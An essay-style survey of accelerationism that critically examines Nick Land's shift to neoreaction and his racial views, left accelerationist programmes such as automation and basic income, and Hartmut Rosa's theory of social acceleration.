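Land began as a critic of capitalism. In a 1988 essay he accused capital of importing cheap labour from poor countries while exporting political trouble to them. Wark quotes his call for "a radical international socialism" and for "new Amazons", women who would break up the nation and the patriarchal family from within. In the Lithuanian-language study *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, Tuomas (2022) calls this almost the only text in which Land clearly opposes capital. By 2007 he was defending capitalism without reservation.

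Commentators disagree about whether Land changed his mind. Wark does not read his later politics back into the early work and thinks he could have gone in other directions, for instance by asking who owns the machines. Tuomas sees one fairly consistent system, with capital always at its centre, in which only Land's attitude changed. Lê, in Aeon, finds an unchanging motive, the wish to break the human habit of treating ourselves as the measure of everything. Land first expected an uprising to do this, and by about 1993 he expected technology to do it better. In his 1988 account, women and the colonised poor gain something from the revolt, but in the later one nobody gains from the technology.

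Land's admiration for China also dates from the 1990s. *Meltdown* praises the Special Economic Zones, the coastal districts that Deng Xiaoping's government began opening to foreign investors in 1980, in a passage on "The Superiority of Far Eastern Marxism". Land left Warwick in 1998, suffered a breakdown and eventually settled in Shanghai. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* (2025), quotes him calling China's mixture of communism and capitalism "the greatest political engine of social and economic development" ever known. Deng's reforms had mixed effects on people's lives, and they were carried out by a large state, which seems at odds with Land's admiration for uncompensated capitalism.

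In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), a series of blog posts, Land explains why he prefers such states. He argues that an elected politician is a caretaker who may be out of office in four years. Any money left in the treasury goes to the other party, so the politician has reason to spend it now, especially on voters, who learn to expect this and demand more. Land concludes that democracy makes a whole society impatient and uses up the savings that would have produced better machines. He writes that for the writers he calls neo-reactionaries, democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself".

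The remedy comes from Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* describes Yarvin as "the closest thing there is to a founder of neoreaction" and Land as the movement's more interesting pole, while e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* casts both men as knights to the investor Peter Thiel's king. Under Yarvin's scheme, a company owns the country. Each share carries one vote, the shareholders elect a board, and the board hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers who pay taxes as rent. If they dislike the service, they may complain or move to another country, but they have no vote. Land summarizes this as "No voice, free exit." Yarvin's closest existing examples are Hong Kong, Dubai and Singapore, which Lee Kuan Yew governed as prime minister for three decades.

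The claim that democracies are impatient is too strong. Norway is a democracy, and since the 1990s its parliaments have saved much of the country's oil income for later generations. The more serious problem is that people harmed by the company-run state cannot vote for relief. A weaver who loses a trade there can only leave, and that helps only if another country will let the weaver in. A state run for profit has good reason to admit young engineers and turn away the old, the sick and the unskilled. Land himself now wants Western countries to restrict immigration, and each country that does so leaves people like the weaver with fewer places to go.

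### Race

Land holds racist views, and his admirers sometimes explain them away. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he treats belief in human equality as a religious dogma that universities, the press and officials enforce. Yarvin calls these institutions the Cathedral. Le insists that Land is describing how people hold the belief, not arguing that the races are unequal.

Land's other statements contradict that defence. In his 2014 blog post "Hyper-Racism", he imagined a "genetically self-filtering elite" that would marry within itself until it started to become a separate species. The New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught, ended its relationship with him in 2017 over his tweets about Muslims and immigrants. According to The New World, he now supports what he calls "race realism", believes that ethnic groups differ in their average traits, and thinks a Democratic victory in the 2028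 American election would be "an utter catastrophe" because of the immigrants it would let in.

None of this follows from his theory. If mankind is a temporary host, it makes no difference to the circuit which people live in England. Tuomas cites Brassier's verdict that Land went from saying that politics is dead to "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff". Land's racial politics also conflicts with his indifference to harm. He gives no weight to what capitalism does to the people in its way, yet he is alarmed about the damage he thinks immigrants will do to societies.

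### New readers

For years Land's audience consisted mostly of art students, philosophers and readers of obscure blogs, but it grew quickly in the autumn of 2025. In October the broadcaster Tucker Carlson devoted much of an episode to him, and a guest on it described AI companies as building demons. That month Land also debated the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin, and the Spectator ran Sobchak's interview with him. The New World published a profile soon afterwards, with the surely exaggerated claim that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a worn copy of his collected writings. In February 2026 Land met Yarvin for the first time, in San Francisco. Lê's essay for Aeon was published in June.

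Some of the interest comes from people who dislike him. A writer in Spike Art Magazine suggests that his prediction has partly come true, though more drably than he imagined, as people lose protections at work and leave more of their thinking to machines. That is a reason to read him, but it doesn't support his view that nobody should resist.

Land seems an odd choice for optimists such as Marc Andreessen, who lists him among his "patron saints". When Sobchak asked Land what his theory could teach us about the present, he replied, "The acceleration isn't progress", and compared it to entropy, the tendency of things to become disordered, "with speed attached".

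### Do owners speed technology up or hold it back?

Land treats capital and technology as one thing, but Le believes they can diverge. Le thinks Land's politics ends up relying on human greed, the sort of thing Land set out to escape in his philosophy, and that scientists under capitalism serve capital. Drawing on Mark Fisher and the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, Le argues that people must fight capitalism politically, if only to free science from it.

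For example, a company may depend on income from a drug patent. If a rival develops a better drug, the company's cheapest response may be to buy the rival and shelve the invention. Owners who protect their profits this way slow technology down, just as Land says governments do.

Land writes in *Meltdown* that investors profit from the system only by conforming to its rule of maximum profit, so an owner who withholds an invention should sooner or later lose to one who uses it. In *Teleoplexy* he expects large corporations and states to obscure acceleration and bend its course, and he thinks the law is wrong to describe capital as something people own. He makes his strongest claim in his 2017 introduction, where he writes that whatever reliably feeds acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital" and that anything that slows it is only a "retardation".

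The reply settles the dispute by defining "capital" so that the drug company stops acting as capital when it shelves the invention. Land's "capital" is then no longer what actual capitalists own and ask governments to protect, and freeing those capitalists from restraint might do nothing to speed it up. Yet *The Dark Enlightenment* proposes handing whole countries to shareholders.

### Is the ending fixed in advance?

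The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek argues in Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* that accelerationism is "far too optimistic". Even human extinction, however horrifying, is a goal, and if history is bound to reach it, then everything that happens on the way has a purpose. Žižek prefers Sigmund Freud's death drive, which on his reading keeps missing its end. On that model, capitalism could go from one crisis to the next for centuries without ever reaching a singularity. The harm it does would then not be transitional, because there would be nothing to transition to.

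Land could answer that he means something more modest by purpose. In *Teleoplexy* he compares the direction of capital to the purposes that biologists find in nature, where eyes are for seeing although nobody planned them. He also allows that research might show the singularity will never come. He says this would leave us with a proper ecological theory of the age of human influence on the planet, presumably because the earth had set the limit. Tuomas thinks the climate crisis may be such a limit, and that Land overlooks it because he is excited about growth.

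The cautious passages are hard to reconcile with the rest. Land has described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future, and he seriously believes that later events can shape earlier ones. In 2010, Noys accused accelerationists of clinging to a remnant of religious providence. Fifteen years later, when Sobchak asked Land whether he was optimistic, Land answered that the interesting questions were about "providence and retrocausality".

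### From "it is happening" to "it is good"

Even if Land is right about where capitalism is going, it does not follow that anyone should help it along, just as a doctor's certainty that a patient will die does not mean the doctor favours the death.

Land would say he never called the process good. In his 2017 introduction he calls it "inherently nihilistic" and writes that it is not to be critiqued because it "is the critique". He seems to mean that capitalism tests every value people hold and discards the ones that cannot keep up, including those we might use to condemn it. He argues similarly in *Meltdown* that you must be insulated from an infection to judge it, and nobody is. But sick people judge their illnesses, and some find cures. Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), describes a position that "immunizes itself against reasons"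 and sees no need to be polite to it.

Land says that the process of acceleration has no room for preferences, but he expresses his own. He writes that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it", which is advice. In *Teleoplexy* he sees "absolute but obscure improvement" in the growth of machine intelligence. In *The Dark Enlightenment* he laments the loss of thrift, foresight and public order. He also told Sobchak that he worries about immigration "because I like liberalism". Liking liberalism is a preference about how people live, so he can't use that claim about the process to dismiss the weaver's wish to go on eating.

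## What does left accelerationism want?

Left accelerationists want to keep the technology that capitalism has built, develop it further than companies do, and put it under collective control so that people can work less. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams thought that Land had seen more sharply than anyone how capitalism remakes the world but was wrong about where it could lead. Unlike Land, they wanted living people to benefit, so they had to explain, as he did not, how people would live between losing their jobs to machines and enjoying the freedom that machines make possible.

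### Folk politics

Srnicek and Williams made their case in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, posted on the blog Critical Legal Thinking on 14 May 2013. They begin with climate breakdown, the spending cuts that followed the financial crisis, and automation, which they expected to leave capitalism unable to support even the former middle classes of rich countries. They complain that the left had responded to these problems with nostalgia for the post-war welfare state or with small protests.

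Srnicek and Williams call the small protests "folk politics", meaning a preference for local, direct and leaderless action. In the Occupy camps of 2011, for example, people slept in city squares, made decisions by consensus in open assemblies, and often declined to issue demands. Within months the police had cleared most of the camps, and the banks carried on as before. Srnicek and Williams think such methods cannot defeat the free-market order, because it has no location and is part of everyday infrastructure. In their book *Inventing the Future* (2015), they call campaigns to save a hospital or stop evictions admirable, but distinguish them from a challenge to that order.

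Srnicek and Williams have a point, since a town that saves its hospital while the national budget shrinks may only shift the closure to another town. But much of what they call folk politics is helping people through present harm, and the hospital's patients cannot wait for a new economy. In *Brometheanism*, the American media theorist Alexander Galloway quotes the book's list of folk-political attachments, which includes feeling, the ethical and "the suffering of the particular". He also suspects that impatience with "culturalist" theory is often impatience with women, queer people and people of colour. Srnicek and Williams could reply that a movement that only helps one victim after another never reaches the cause. That is true, but some victims may die before a movement that puts the cause first can help them.

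### Speed, springboards and a plan for Chile

Srnicek and Williams base their disagreement with Land on a distinction between speed and acceleration. A company that releases a slightly better phone every autumn moves fast, but always towards the same goal. Acceleration, in their sense, is "navigational", because it includes choosing where to go. The usage has some support in physics, where a car that turns a corner at a steady speed is accelerating. They note that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day. Instead, they say, work has spread into the rest of life, while companies fight over patents and sell marginally better gadgets. Williams adds in his e-flux essay that Land's vision made more sense in the 1990s, when dance music seemed to sound like an inhuman future, than it does now.

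Srnicek and Williams object to the direction in which capitalism steers technology, so they see no reason to destroy the technology. They write that existing infrastructure "is not a capitalist stage to be smashed, but a springboard". For example, a supermarket's software predicts what each shop will sell tomorrow and sends lorries accordingly. The owners use it to cut costs, but a city could use it to feed everyone with little waste. They also expect existing technologies to have unused features that will matter later, just as feathers kept animals warm before they were used for flight.

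But machines can be hard to separate from the purposes of the people who ordered them. The American writer Jasper Bernes argued in the journal Endnotes in 2013 that global logistics exists largely to let companies play low-paid workers in one country off against those in another, so people who wanted to end that practice would have little use for much of the system. *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State*, an essay in the art magazine Fillip, objects to treating technology as something that moves by itself, when machines replaced human muscle largely by burning fossil fuel. This is awkward for two authors who rank climate breakdown as the gravest threat. Turner, in his review of their book, recalls that some of the people who sold the public on social media believed in shared ownership and open code, but their invention became a set of sponsored platforms for selfies and surveillance.

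Repurposing is still possible. Railways in India served the colonial army and also carried grain to hungry districts. But someone has to examine each port, power station and program and decide whether it is worth having, and the manifesto has little about that work.

Srnicek and Williams also insist on economic planning, because they think it naive to expect people to invent a new economy spontaneously after a revolution. Their model is Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government started in Chile in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. The government had taken over many firms and had few people who could run them. Beer's team connected factories to Santiago by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. Managers sent in figures such as output and absences, and a computer program compared them with expected values. If a figure looked abnormal, the factory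 had a set time to fix the problem before the program alerted higher officials. In October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against Allende, officials used the telex network to find open roads and direct the trucks still running, which helped keep food moving. Eleven months later the army overthrew Allende, and the new rulers dropped the project.

The manifesto overstates how democratic Cybersyn was when it credits the project with a democratic platform built into the technology. The historian Eden Medina found in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that the engineers who modelled the factories often dealt with managers and passed over the workers. Beer did design a device that would let citizens signal their satisfaction from home, but Chile never adopted it. Srnicek and Williams blame political and technological constraints for the failure of Cybersyn and of similar Soviet experiments.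 Computers have since removed the technological constraint, but such a project would still face opposition from the military, as in Chile, and from ministries, as in the Soviet Union, where they resisted a national computer network that threatened their power. An essay from the Institute of Network Cultures uses the same two cases to examine the political limits of such planning, which is probably the more useful question.

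### Four demands

*Inventing the Future* sets out a more concrete programme than the manifesto, which consisted mostly of slogans. Its four demands are to automate as much work as possible, shorten the working week, pay everyone a basic income, and weaken the work ethic, the belief that people deserve a living only if they work for it.

The demands depend on one another. In Heinrich's criticism of Marx, an employer can make a piece by machine for 60 pence or pay a worker 50 pence to make it, and so keeps the worker. If a basic income covered rent and food, nobody would have to accept dreary work at 50 pence, and the employer would have to offer 70. The machine would then be cheaper, so the employer would buy it. Srnicek and Williams hope for a positive feedback loop in which scarcer labour leads employers to bring in machines, and the machines reduce the need for labour. Workers who left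 their jobs this way would still have the basic income, which the handloom weavers never had.

A shorter working week shares out the work that remains after automation. If a firm has 100 workers on 40-hour weeks and new machines cut the hours it needs from 4,000 to 3,200 a week, it can dismiss 20 people or keep all 100 on 32 hours. If it keeps everyone at the old weekly wage, it saves nothing on wages and still has to pay for the machines. If it dismisses 20 people, it saves a fifth of its wage bill. Whether the machines lead to a four-day week or unemployment depends on whether the workers or the firm get that fifth.

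Srnicek and Williams say the basic income must be enough to live on, go to everyone, and come on top of public services such as health care. A smaller payment might only let employers offer lower wages. Their attack on the work ethic matters because voters who think idleness is shameful will not pay for a basic income, and because people who lose their jobs can suffer from shame as well as poverty.

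### If the machines come first

Under the plan, a basic income lets people refuse bad jobs, and machines then do that work. But a company can install machines next month, while a basic income needs a majority in parliament. If automation comes first, people lose their jobs before they have a basic income to live on.

People replaced by machines also lose their best means of winning concessions. Workers get concessions largely by threatening to stop work, and the threat is strong only while an employer needs them. The mill hands who campaigned for the ten-hour day still ran the mills, and even they needed the landlords' help to win it. People who have already been replaced have no labor to withhold, so they must rely on votes and protest.

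There would be money to support workers replaced by machines, but other people would have it. Suppose 100 workers earn £100 each a week and pay £30 each in tax, which gives the government £3,000. If machines replace half of them, the tax on wages falls to £1,500, while paying each unemployed worker just £40 a week costs £2,000. Employers save £5,000 a week in wages. After the cost of the machines, the rest goes to the machines' owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. The government could easily support the unemployed by taxing this money, if it could make the owners pay. Any delay in doing so is one cause of a transition dip, the period in which living standards fall before the gains arrive.

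A basic income and a shorter week would still help if they came late, but they would not support people through the loss of their jobs. A payment that starts five years after a dismissal does not bring back a lost house or trade. Srnicek and Williams designed a good transition, but it protects only the people it reaches before they lose their jobs.

*Pyrrhic Victories*, Hirst and Houseman's 2015 commentary for an online symposium on the book, presses the point further. Hirst and Houseman teach international politics and are sympathetic to the book's boldness. They observe that full automation is, by the book's own account, out of reach in practice, and that even approaching it could take decades. The demand will therefore produce partial automation under capitalism, with plenty of dangerous and badly paid jobs left over. The ideal of full automation lends "an emancipatory sheen" to each step,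 and the people most at risk are asked to celebrate. They compare this to theodicy, the religious attempt to justify evil as part of God's plan.

The comparison shows how easily a wish to prevent harm can turn into acceptance of it. But it is too harsh on Srnicek and Williams, who never ask for automation alone. The danger is that a government will adopt automation, which companies already favour, and leave their other three demands for later.

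The book is also weakest on people abroad. It "will mostly leave aside" the world beyond the rich countries, though it adds that automation is a global problem. Hirst and Houseman expect that if one country introduced the programme, companies would move away or shift the worst work to poorer places. Even if companies stayed, garment workers in Dhaka, where the muslin weavers starved, would lose orders when a country automated its clothing industry, and that country would support only its own dismissed workers.

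### Why the authors dropped the word

*Inventing the Future* hardly uses the word "accelerationism". Srnicek told the Guardian in 2017 that the word had become too popular, and that he and his co-author did not want everything to go faster. He said that demanding a shorter working week is "arguing for people's lives to slow down". A commenter on the original blog post had seen the problem with the word early on and suggested "redirecting" or "repurposing" instead.

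Land saw the change as a defeat. He wrote that same year that left accelerationism seemed to have "deconstructed itself back into traditional socialist politics". He is partly right, since trade unions were demanding shorter hours long before accelerationism, but an old demand that works is more useful than a new philosophy to someone whose job is at stake.

### Does suffering have a meaning?

A group of philosophers gave left accelerationism its deeper argument that human nature does not limit what people may change. Ray Brassier, Land's former student, calls this view Prometheanism, after Prometheus, the Greek god who stole fire for human beings. *Prometheanism and its Critics* (2014) defines it as the claim that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to what we can achieve or how we can transform ourselves.

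His main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who worries that by redesigning human beings, engineers will upset a fragile balance between what people make and what life gives them. Dupuy draws on Ivan Illich, a priest and critic of modern medicine, who held that birth, suffering and death are part of the human condition and that refusing to accept them is itself a sickness. In Dupuy's view, traditional cultures helped people make sense of pain, and a society that tries only to abolish pain will lose that ability.

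Brassier asks how much suffering we are supposed to accept, and which kinds. People once had to endure surgery without anaesthetic, and few patients today feel that anaesthetic makes their lives less meaningful. He advises us to be "very wary of anyone telling us our suffering means something". He grants that people find meaning in illness and grief, but says it does not follow that they need them to live meaningful lives. He also thinks the idea of a natural balance is religious, because it assumes that the world came with an order we ought to respect. In his view nobody made the world, so there is no order to violate.

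This argument is a strong reply to anyone who would leave a harm alone because it is natural. It also counts against accelerationists, though Brassier doesn't draw that conclusion. If suffering has no hidden meaning, the factories that came later cannot give meaning to the weavers' hunger.

Brassier quotes the novelist J. G. Ballard's remark that all progress is "savage and violent", and answers that this does not necessarily disqualify it as progress. He writes that some savageries are better than others and that we have to tell them apart, but he offers no test for doing so. Anyone deciding whether to close a mine would want to know at least whether the miners had a say and who would pay their rent.

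O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, suggests a Buddhist amendment. Perhaps impermanence is unavoidable, and we suffer because we want things to last. If so, people could reduce suffering by changing what they want as well as by changing the world. This may be wise advice for people facing death, but it is poor advice for workers who haven't been paid.

### Revising the human

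Reza Negarestani made the constructive case in *The Labor of the Inhuman* (2014). He says we are human because we give reasons and ask for them. Anyone who makes a commitment takes on its consequences, including unforeseen ones, and has to revise other beliefs to fit. For example, after men declared in the eighteenth century that all men are born free, enslaved people and women could quote the declaration to claim the same freedom. To keep the commitment, people had to change their idea of who counted as human. Negarestani thinks this revision never ends. Whoever commits to humanity begins erasing its portrait "backwards from the future", as O'Sullivan quotes him. He sees freedom as the continuous "unlearning of slavery".

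The most concrete version came in 2015 from Laboria Cuboniks, a collective of six women, in *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation*. They reject appeals to nature because people have so often used them to justify subordinating women and mistreating those who do not fit either sex, and they end the manifesto by urging readers to change nature if it is unjust. For example, they want people to have free access to hormones and the knowledge to use them. They also want to abolish gender, by which they mean ending its power to limit what someone may do, so that many ways of living can flourish.

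Laboria Cuboniks are also franker about danger than Srnicek and Williams were in 2013. They acknowledge that new technologies carry serious risks of abuse, especially for the weak, and that the women who assemble electronics are badly paid. They conclude that the people at risk should help design the tools. This is a better answer to the harms of transition than anything in Brassier or Negarestani, although it leaves open what should happen when those people oppose a tool altogether.

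Critics of accelerationism as a whole argue that it has lost sight of ordinary welfare. In *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), the American philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim compare accelerationism with its apparent opposite, an ecological pessimism that would have us live humbly with the earth. According to Noys, they show that both share irrational commitments, including a fondness for myth. The philosopher Carolyn Culbertson, who endorsed the book, says Fluss and Frim charge both with giving up the ability "to reason about general human welfare".

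The charge against Negarestani is that if "human" is always under revision, nobody can say what is good for people alive today. An engineer can tell whether a change improves a bridge because a bridge is meant to carry people across. If the engineer could also redefine what a bridge is, a collapse might not have to count as a failure.

Negarestani can answer the accusation of irrationalism, since he allows a revision only where someone can give reasons for it, and "this hurts me" is a reason. This would be a strong reply if he held that such reasons always bind. But he values the ability to reason, and many of those who can be hurt cannot argue. O'Sullivan observes that he leaves feeling out of his account. Newson (2026) raises a related problem in a review of Peter Wolfendale, a British philosopher who explains freedom as a kind of computation. If language makes reason possible, one might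 expect Wolfendale to rank a fluent chatbot above a dog or a newborn baby. He avoids this by denying that language models make real inferences, comparing them to trained parrots, but this leaves the baby's status unsettled. Any theory meant to protect people during a transition has to start from their capacity to suffer.

Gordon (2021), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, makes a more Marxist complaint. He thinks the left accelerationists imagine a new, technologically altered human being who has already escaped the conflict between labour and capital, while actual workers are still in it.

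### Is every tactic that works a good one?

The manifesto's passage on tactics has worried readers on the left more than any of its philosophy. Srnicek and Williams write that the "only criterion" of a good tactic is whether it brings significant success. They say the left has made a fetish of openness and inclusion, and that "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion all have their place", though not the only place. They define real democracy by its goal, collective self-mastery, rather than simply by voting or assemblies. Collective self-mastery means people jointly understanding and governing their society.

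Read generously, the passage is less alarming than it sounds. If the goal is self-mastery, a tactic that leaves people ruled by a clique has failed, whatever else it achieves. Some secrecy is also harmless, as when strikers keep the employer out of their planning meetings. But keeping a plan from an opponent is different from keeping it from the people it will harm. A left government that secretly agreed to automate the ports, and told the dockers afterwards, might raise output enough to fund a shorter working week for everyone, but the dockers would have had no part in the self-mastery that was the goal. The manifesto has no rule against this. It calls for vertical authority that is "collectively controlled" and "legitimate", but it proposes no procedure to replace votes and assemblies in making it so.

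Their model of organization widens the gap. They admire the Mont Pelerin Society, the circle of free-market thinkers that Friedrich Hayek founded in 1947, for patiently developing ideas until politicians were ready to use them. But a movement for collective self-mastery needs the consent of the people who would lose their jobs, while Hayek's allies did not need the consent of the miners and steelworkers who later lost theirs.

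Hirst and Houseman object that means which contradict their ends tend to replace those ends. They quote the 2015 book's passage on hegemony, the power of one group to make its outlook everyone's common sense, which may involve prison and police violence against those who will not follow, and they read this as part of the programme. The passage describes how hegemony works and need not be a recommendation, but the book does recommend hegemony, so it should explain how its version would treat people who refused.

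The manifesto also ends by presenting a choice between global postcapitalism and a slide into permanent crisis and ecological collapse. Someone who believes these are the only options can justify nearly any harm to anyone, which is a reason to put the protections in writing beforehand.

### Can technology be separated from capital?

Land's objection is simpler. He answered the manifesto on his blog in February and March 2014, and in 2017 he summarized his view, writing that Srnicek and Williams could divide left from right only by introducing a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. In his view, firms build better machines because they must compete and reinvest, so a society that removed the competition would lose the machines too. He mocked the manifesto as a call for "a new Leninism without the NEP". The NEP was Lenin's New Economic Policy of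 1921, which let peasants sell surplus grain on the market again amid spreading famine and peasant revolt.

The jibe points to a weakness in the manifesto. To show that Marxists had always valued technology, Srnicek and Williams quote Lenin in 1918 calling for planned organization that holds tens of millions of people to a single standard. Within three years, that kind of planning had helped cause a famine that killed several million people, and Lenin retreated from it. Srnicek and Williams want to combine "The Plan" with the improvised order of "The Network", which suggests that they know the danger, but they do not mention the famine.

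As a general claim, though, Land's objection is too strong. An American government agency paid for the network that became the internet, and two rival governments ran the race to the moon, which the manifesto describes fondly. Land can appeal to his definition of capital, but a definition cannot settle whether public ownership would slow research. The history of planned economies supports him better, since they did well at making rockets and steel but fell behind in nearly everything that ordinary people wanted to buy.

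The demands of 2015 could be met without separating technological progress from capitalism, which Land argues is impossible. A government can tax machines, shorten the working week and pay a basic income while companies go on competing. Workers in rich countries work about half the hours their predecessors did in 1870, and technology has kept advancing. If Land is right that a fast economy needs capital, left accelerationists could still make that economy kinder. This would disappoint Srnicek and Williams, who hoped to get beyond capitalism altogether.

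### Srnicek after accelerationism

Srnicek, who teaches at King's College London, has since written mostly about who owns technology. *Platform Capitalism* (2017) explains how companies such as Google and Amazon profit by owning the systems that everyone else must use to do business, and why they tend towards monopoly. He ends by suggesting that governments build public platforms, a more cautious idea than taking over existing ones to move beyond capitalism.

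*After Work* (2023), by Nick Srnicek and Helen Hester, a member of Laboria Cuboniks, turns to unpaid work in the home. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners spread through rich countries during the twentieth century, yet for decades full-time housewives spent about as long on housework as before, because standards of cleanliness rose and each household did everything separately. This weakens the cruder hopes for automation in the 2013 manifesto, since the time that machines saved went on more laundry. Hester and Srnicek propose shared care and public facilities so that people can keep the hours they save.

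Srnicek's latest book, *Silicon Empires* (2025), follows the contest among technology companies, and between the United States and China, to control artificial intelligence and profit from it. The manifesto had treated the infrastructure of capitalism as something the left could take over and redirect. The machines he studies in the new book belong to a few very large companies, and both states regard them as strategic assets. A basic income would have to draw on those companies' profits, and most of the profits accrue in countries where a laid-off clerk in Manila or Nairobi has no vote.

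## Is the world speeding up, and can anyone steer it?

Land and the left accelerationists want different futures, and they also disagree about facts. Land believes capitalism keeps getting faster, while Alex Williams and Mark Fisher believed it had stalled. People also dispute whether anyone can direct the process, and the answer affects how much anyone is to blame for the harm it does.

### Three kinds of acceleration

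The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives the clearest account of what speeding up means in *What Is Social Acceleration?* (2013). He argues that not everything is getting faster. He defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time, such as kilometres per hour or jobs per working life, and separates three kinds. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means that what people have learned goes out of date sooner. A typesetter who learned to cast lines of hot metal in 1960 could expect to do it until retirement, but by the late 1980s computers had made the skill nearly useless. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people fit more into a day by eating faster, resting less or doing two things at once.

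Faster machines seldom slow life down, even though they save time on each task. Rosa uses e-mail to explain why. Suppose someone used to write ten letters a day at ten minutes each, or 100 minutes in total. An e-mail takes half as long, but if they now write forty a day, they spend 200 minutes. E-mail made the extra messages possible but didn't force anyone to write them, so something else must be pushing people to do more.

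Rosa thinks the three kinds of acceleration drive one another in a circle. Trejo-Mathys (2013), introducing his translation of Rosa's *Social Acceleration*, explains that new technology changes how people live and work. People then hurry to keep up, and because they are short of time, they want more technology to save it. A hotel owner, for instance, finds that guests have begun comparing prices online. She checks her rivals' rates every evening, gets tired of it, and buys a program that adjusts her own rates. When the other hotels do the same, prices change by the hour and she has something new to keep up with.

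Each part of the circle also has an outside cause. Competition drives technology by rewarding companies that are slightly ahead and ruining those slightly behind. Specialization drives social change, since each group of experts transforms its own field and everyone else has to adjust. People who no longer count on eternal life try to fit as many experiences as they can into this one. That last claim is the hardest to test, though it would explain why rich people with plenty of free time still feel rushed.

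The evidence that social change is speeding up is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Rosa repeats a well-known comparison in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13, and the internet took barely four. But 50 million people were a much larger share of the world's population in the 1920s than in the 1990s, and people can buy a new device without changing how they live. Rosa admits that sociologists have no agreed way to measure the rate of social change.

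Rosa calls the result "frenetic standstill", in which everything moves but nothing important changes. According to Bart Zantvoort's summary of the theory on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Rosa attributes this to technology and the economy changing too fast for democratic debate to keep up, so that societies lose the ability to plan.

Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, compare capitalism to a bicycle, which stays upright only while it moves. If better machines raise what each of a firm's 100 workers can make by 3% a year, and the firm goes on selling the same amount, after ten years it needs only about 74 of them. It has to keep growing to keep everyone employed.

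Rosa's account also explains why a fast society often harms people by slowing them down. He counts unemployment as a forced slowing down when it falls on workers who cannot match the pace of production, and he thinks depression may sometimes be a reaction to the pressure to hurry. People who drop out for several years may return to find their skills and contacts worthless. Telling someone who has lost a trade to wait until things settle is therefore dangerous advice.

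### Has capitalism run dry?

Land described commerce and industry as exciting each other in a feedback circuit, which implies that change should be getting faster everywhere. In the June 2013 issue of e-flux journal, edited by Gean Moreno, several writers said it was not. Williams's essay in that issue, *Escape Velocities* (2013), says that the engine Land admired "has run dry". Williams saw slightly better gadgets, frozen politics and a culture that recycled its past. He cited the space programmes, which had shrunk since the 1970s, as a future that people had expected and then lost.

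In the same issue, Fisher wrote of "profound cultural deceleration" and claimed that even the most up-to-date radio station played nothing you couldn't have heard in the 1990s. This is exaggerated, since grime and dubstep, which emerged in the early 2000s, would probably have surprised a listener in 1995. He thought popular music had changed so quickly from the 1950s to 2000 because it brought together new drugs, new machines, science fiction and social movements. Companies sold the records but did not supply most of these.

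Xenogothic describes the accelerationism that bloggers built on this mood after the 2008 crash as "a tow rope for a generation going nowhere fast". Land could reply that critics' boredom is a poor measure of an economy, so better measures are worth examining.

Economists usually measure productivity by output per hour of work. In American business it grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, fast enough to double in 25 years. From 2007 to 2019 it grew by about 1.5% a year, which would take 47 years to double it. British productivity grew by about 2% a year before the 2008 crash and has grown at roughly a quarter of that rate since. These figures support Williams, because productivity in a runaway process should not take longer to double than it did in the 1950s.

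The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found a likely cause in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared growth with the number of researchers needed to produce it. Computer chips had improved at a steady rate for decades, but keeping up that rate came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so research effort had to double in that time just to keep growth steady. This is the reverse of Land's circuit, in which each round makes the next one easier.

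That finding is now out of date, because it describes a period when only people could do research. AI systems now produce original mathematics and do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so the number of human researchers no longer limits the number of ideas as it did. This is the closest thing yet to the loop Land described, and it makes Williams's complaint about gadgets look dated.

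The wider economy has responded much less clearly. American output per hour grew by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than in the decade before but ordinary by older standards, and the improvement began before most firms made much use of AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, and the paper ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. The study covers the first two years of chatbots, when they were far weaker than current systems, so it provides little evidence about 2026.

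Rosa offers a reason to expect such a delay. When a fast process depends on a slow one, the fast one has to wait. A program may design a promising drug in an afternoon, but patients still have to take it for months before doctors know whether it works. Land would consider this testing a brake, but the patients would probably be glad of it.

### Anti-praxis

Unconditional accelerationists think it matters little who is right about the speed. They argue that the process is too large and complex for any collective political project to direct, a position known as anti-praxis.

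In *Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis*, the blogger Vincent Garton argues that the accumulation of capital and the growing complexity of society dwarf anything a person or party can do on purpose. He answers the old revolutionary question "What is to be done?" with "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". He thinks people remain free to pursue whatever they find good, provided they realise that the main ends they serve are not their own. Those who propose to "save humanity", in his view, deserve "Olympian laughter". Neon Vagabond, a website with a copy of Xenogothic's reading guide to the subject, carries long extracts from the piece.

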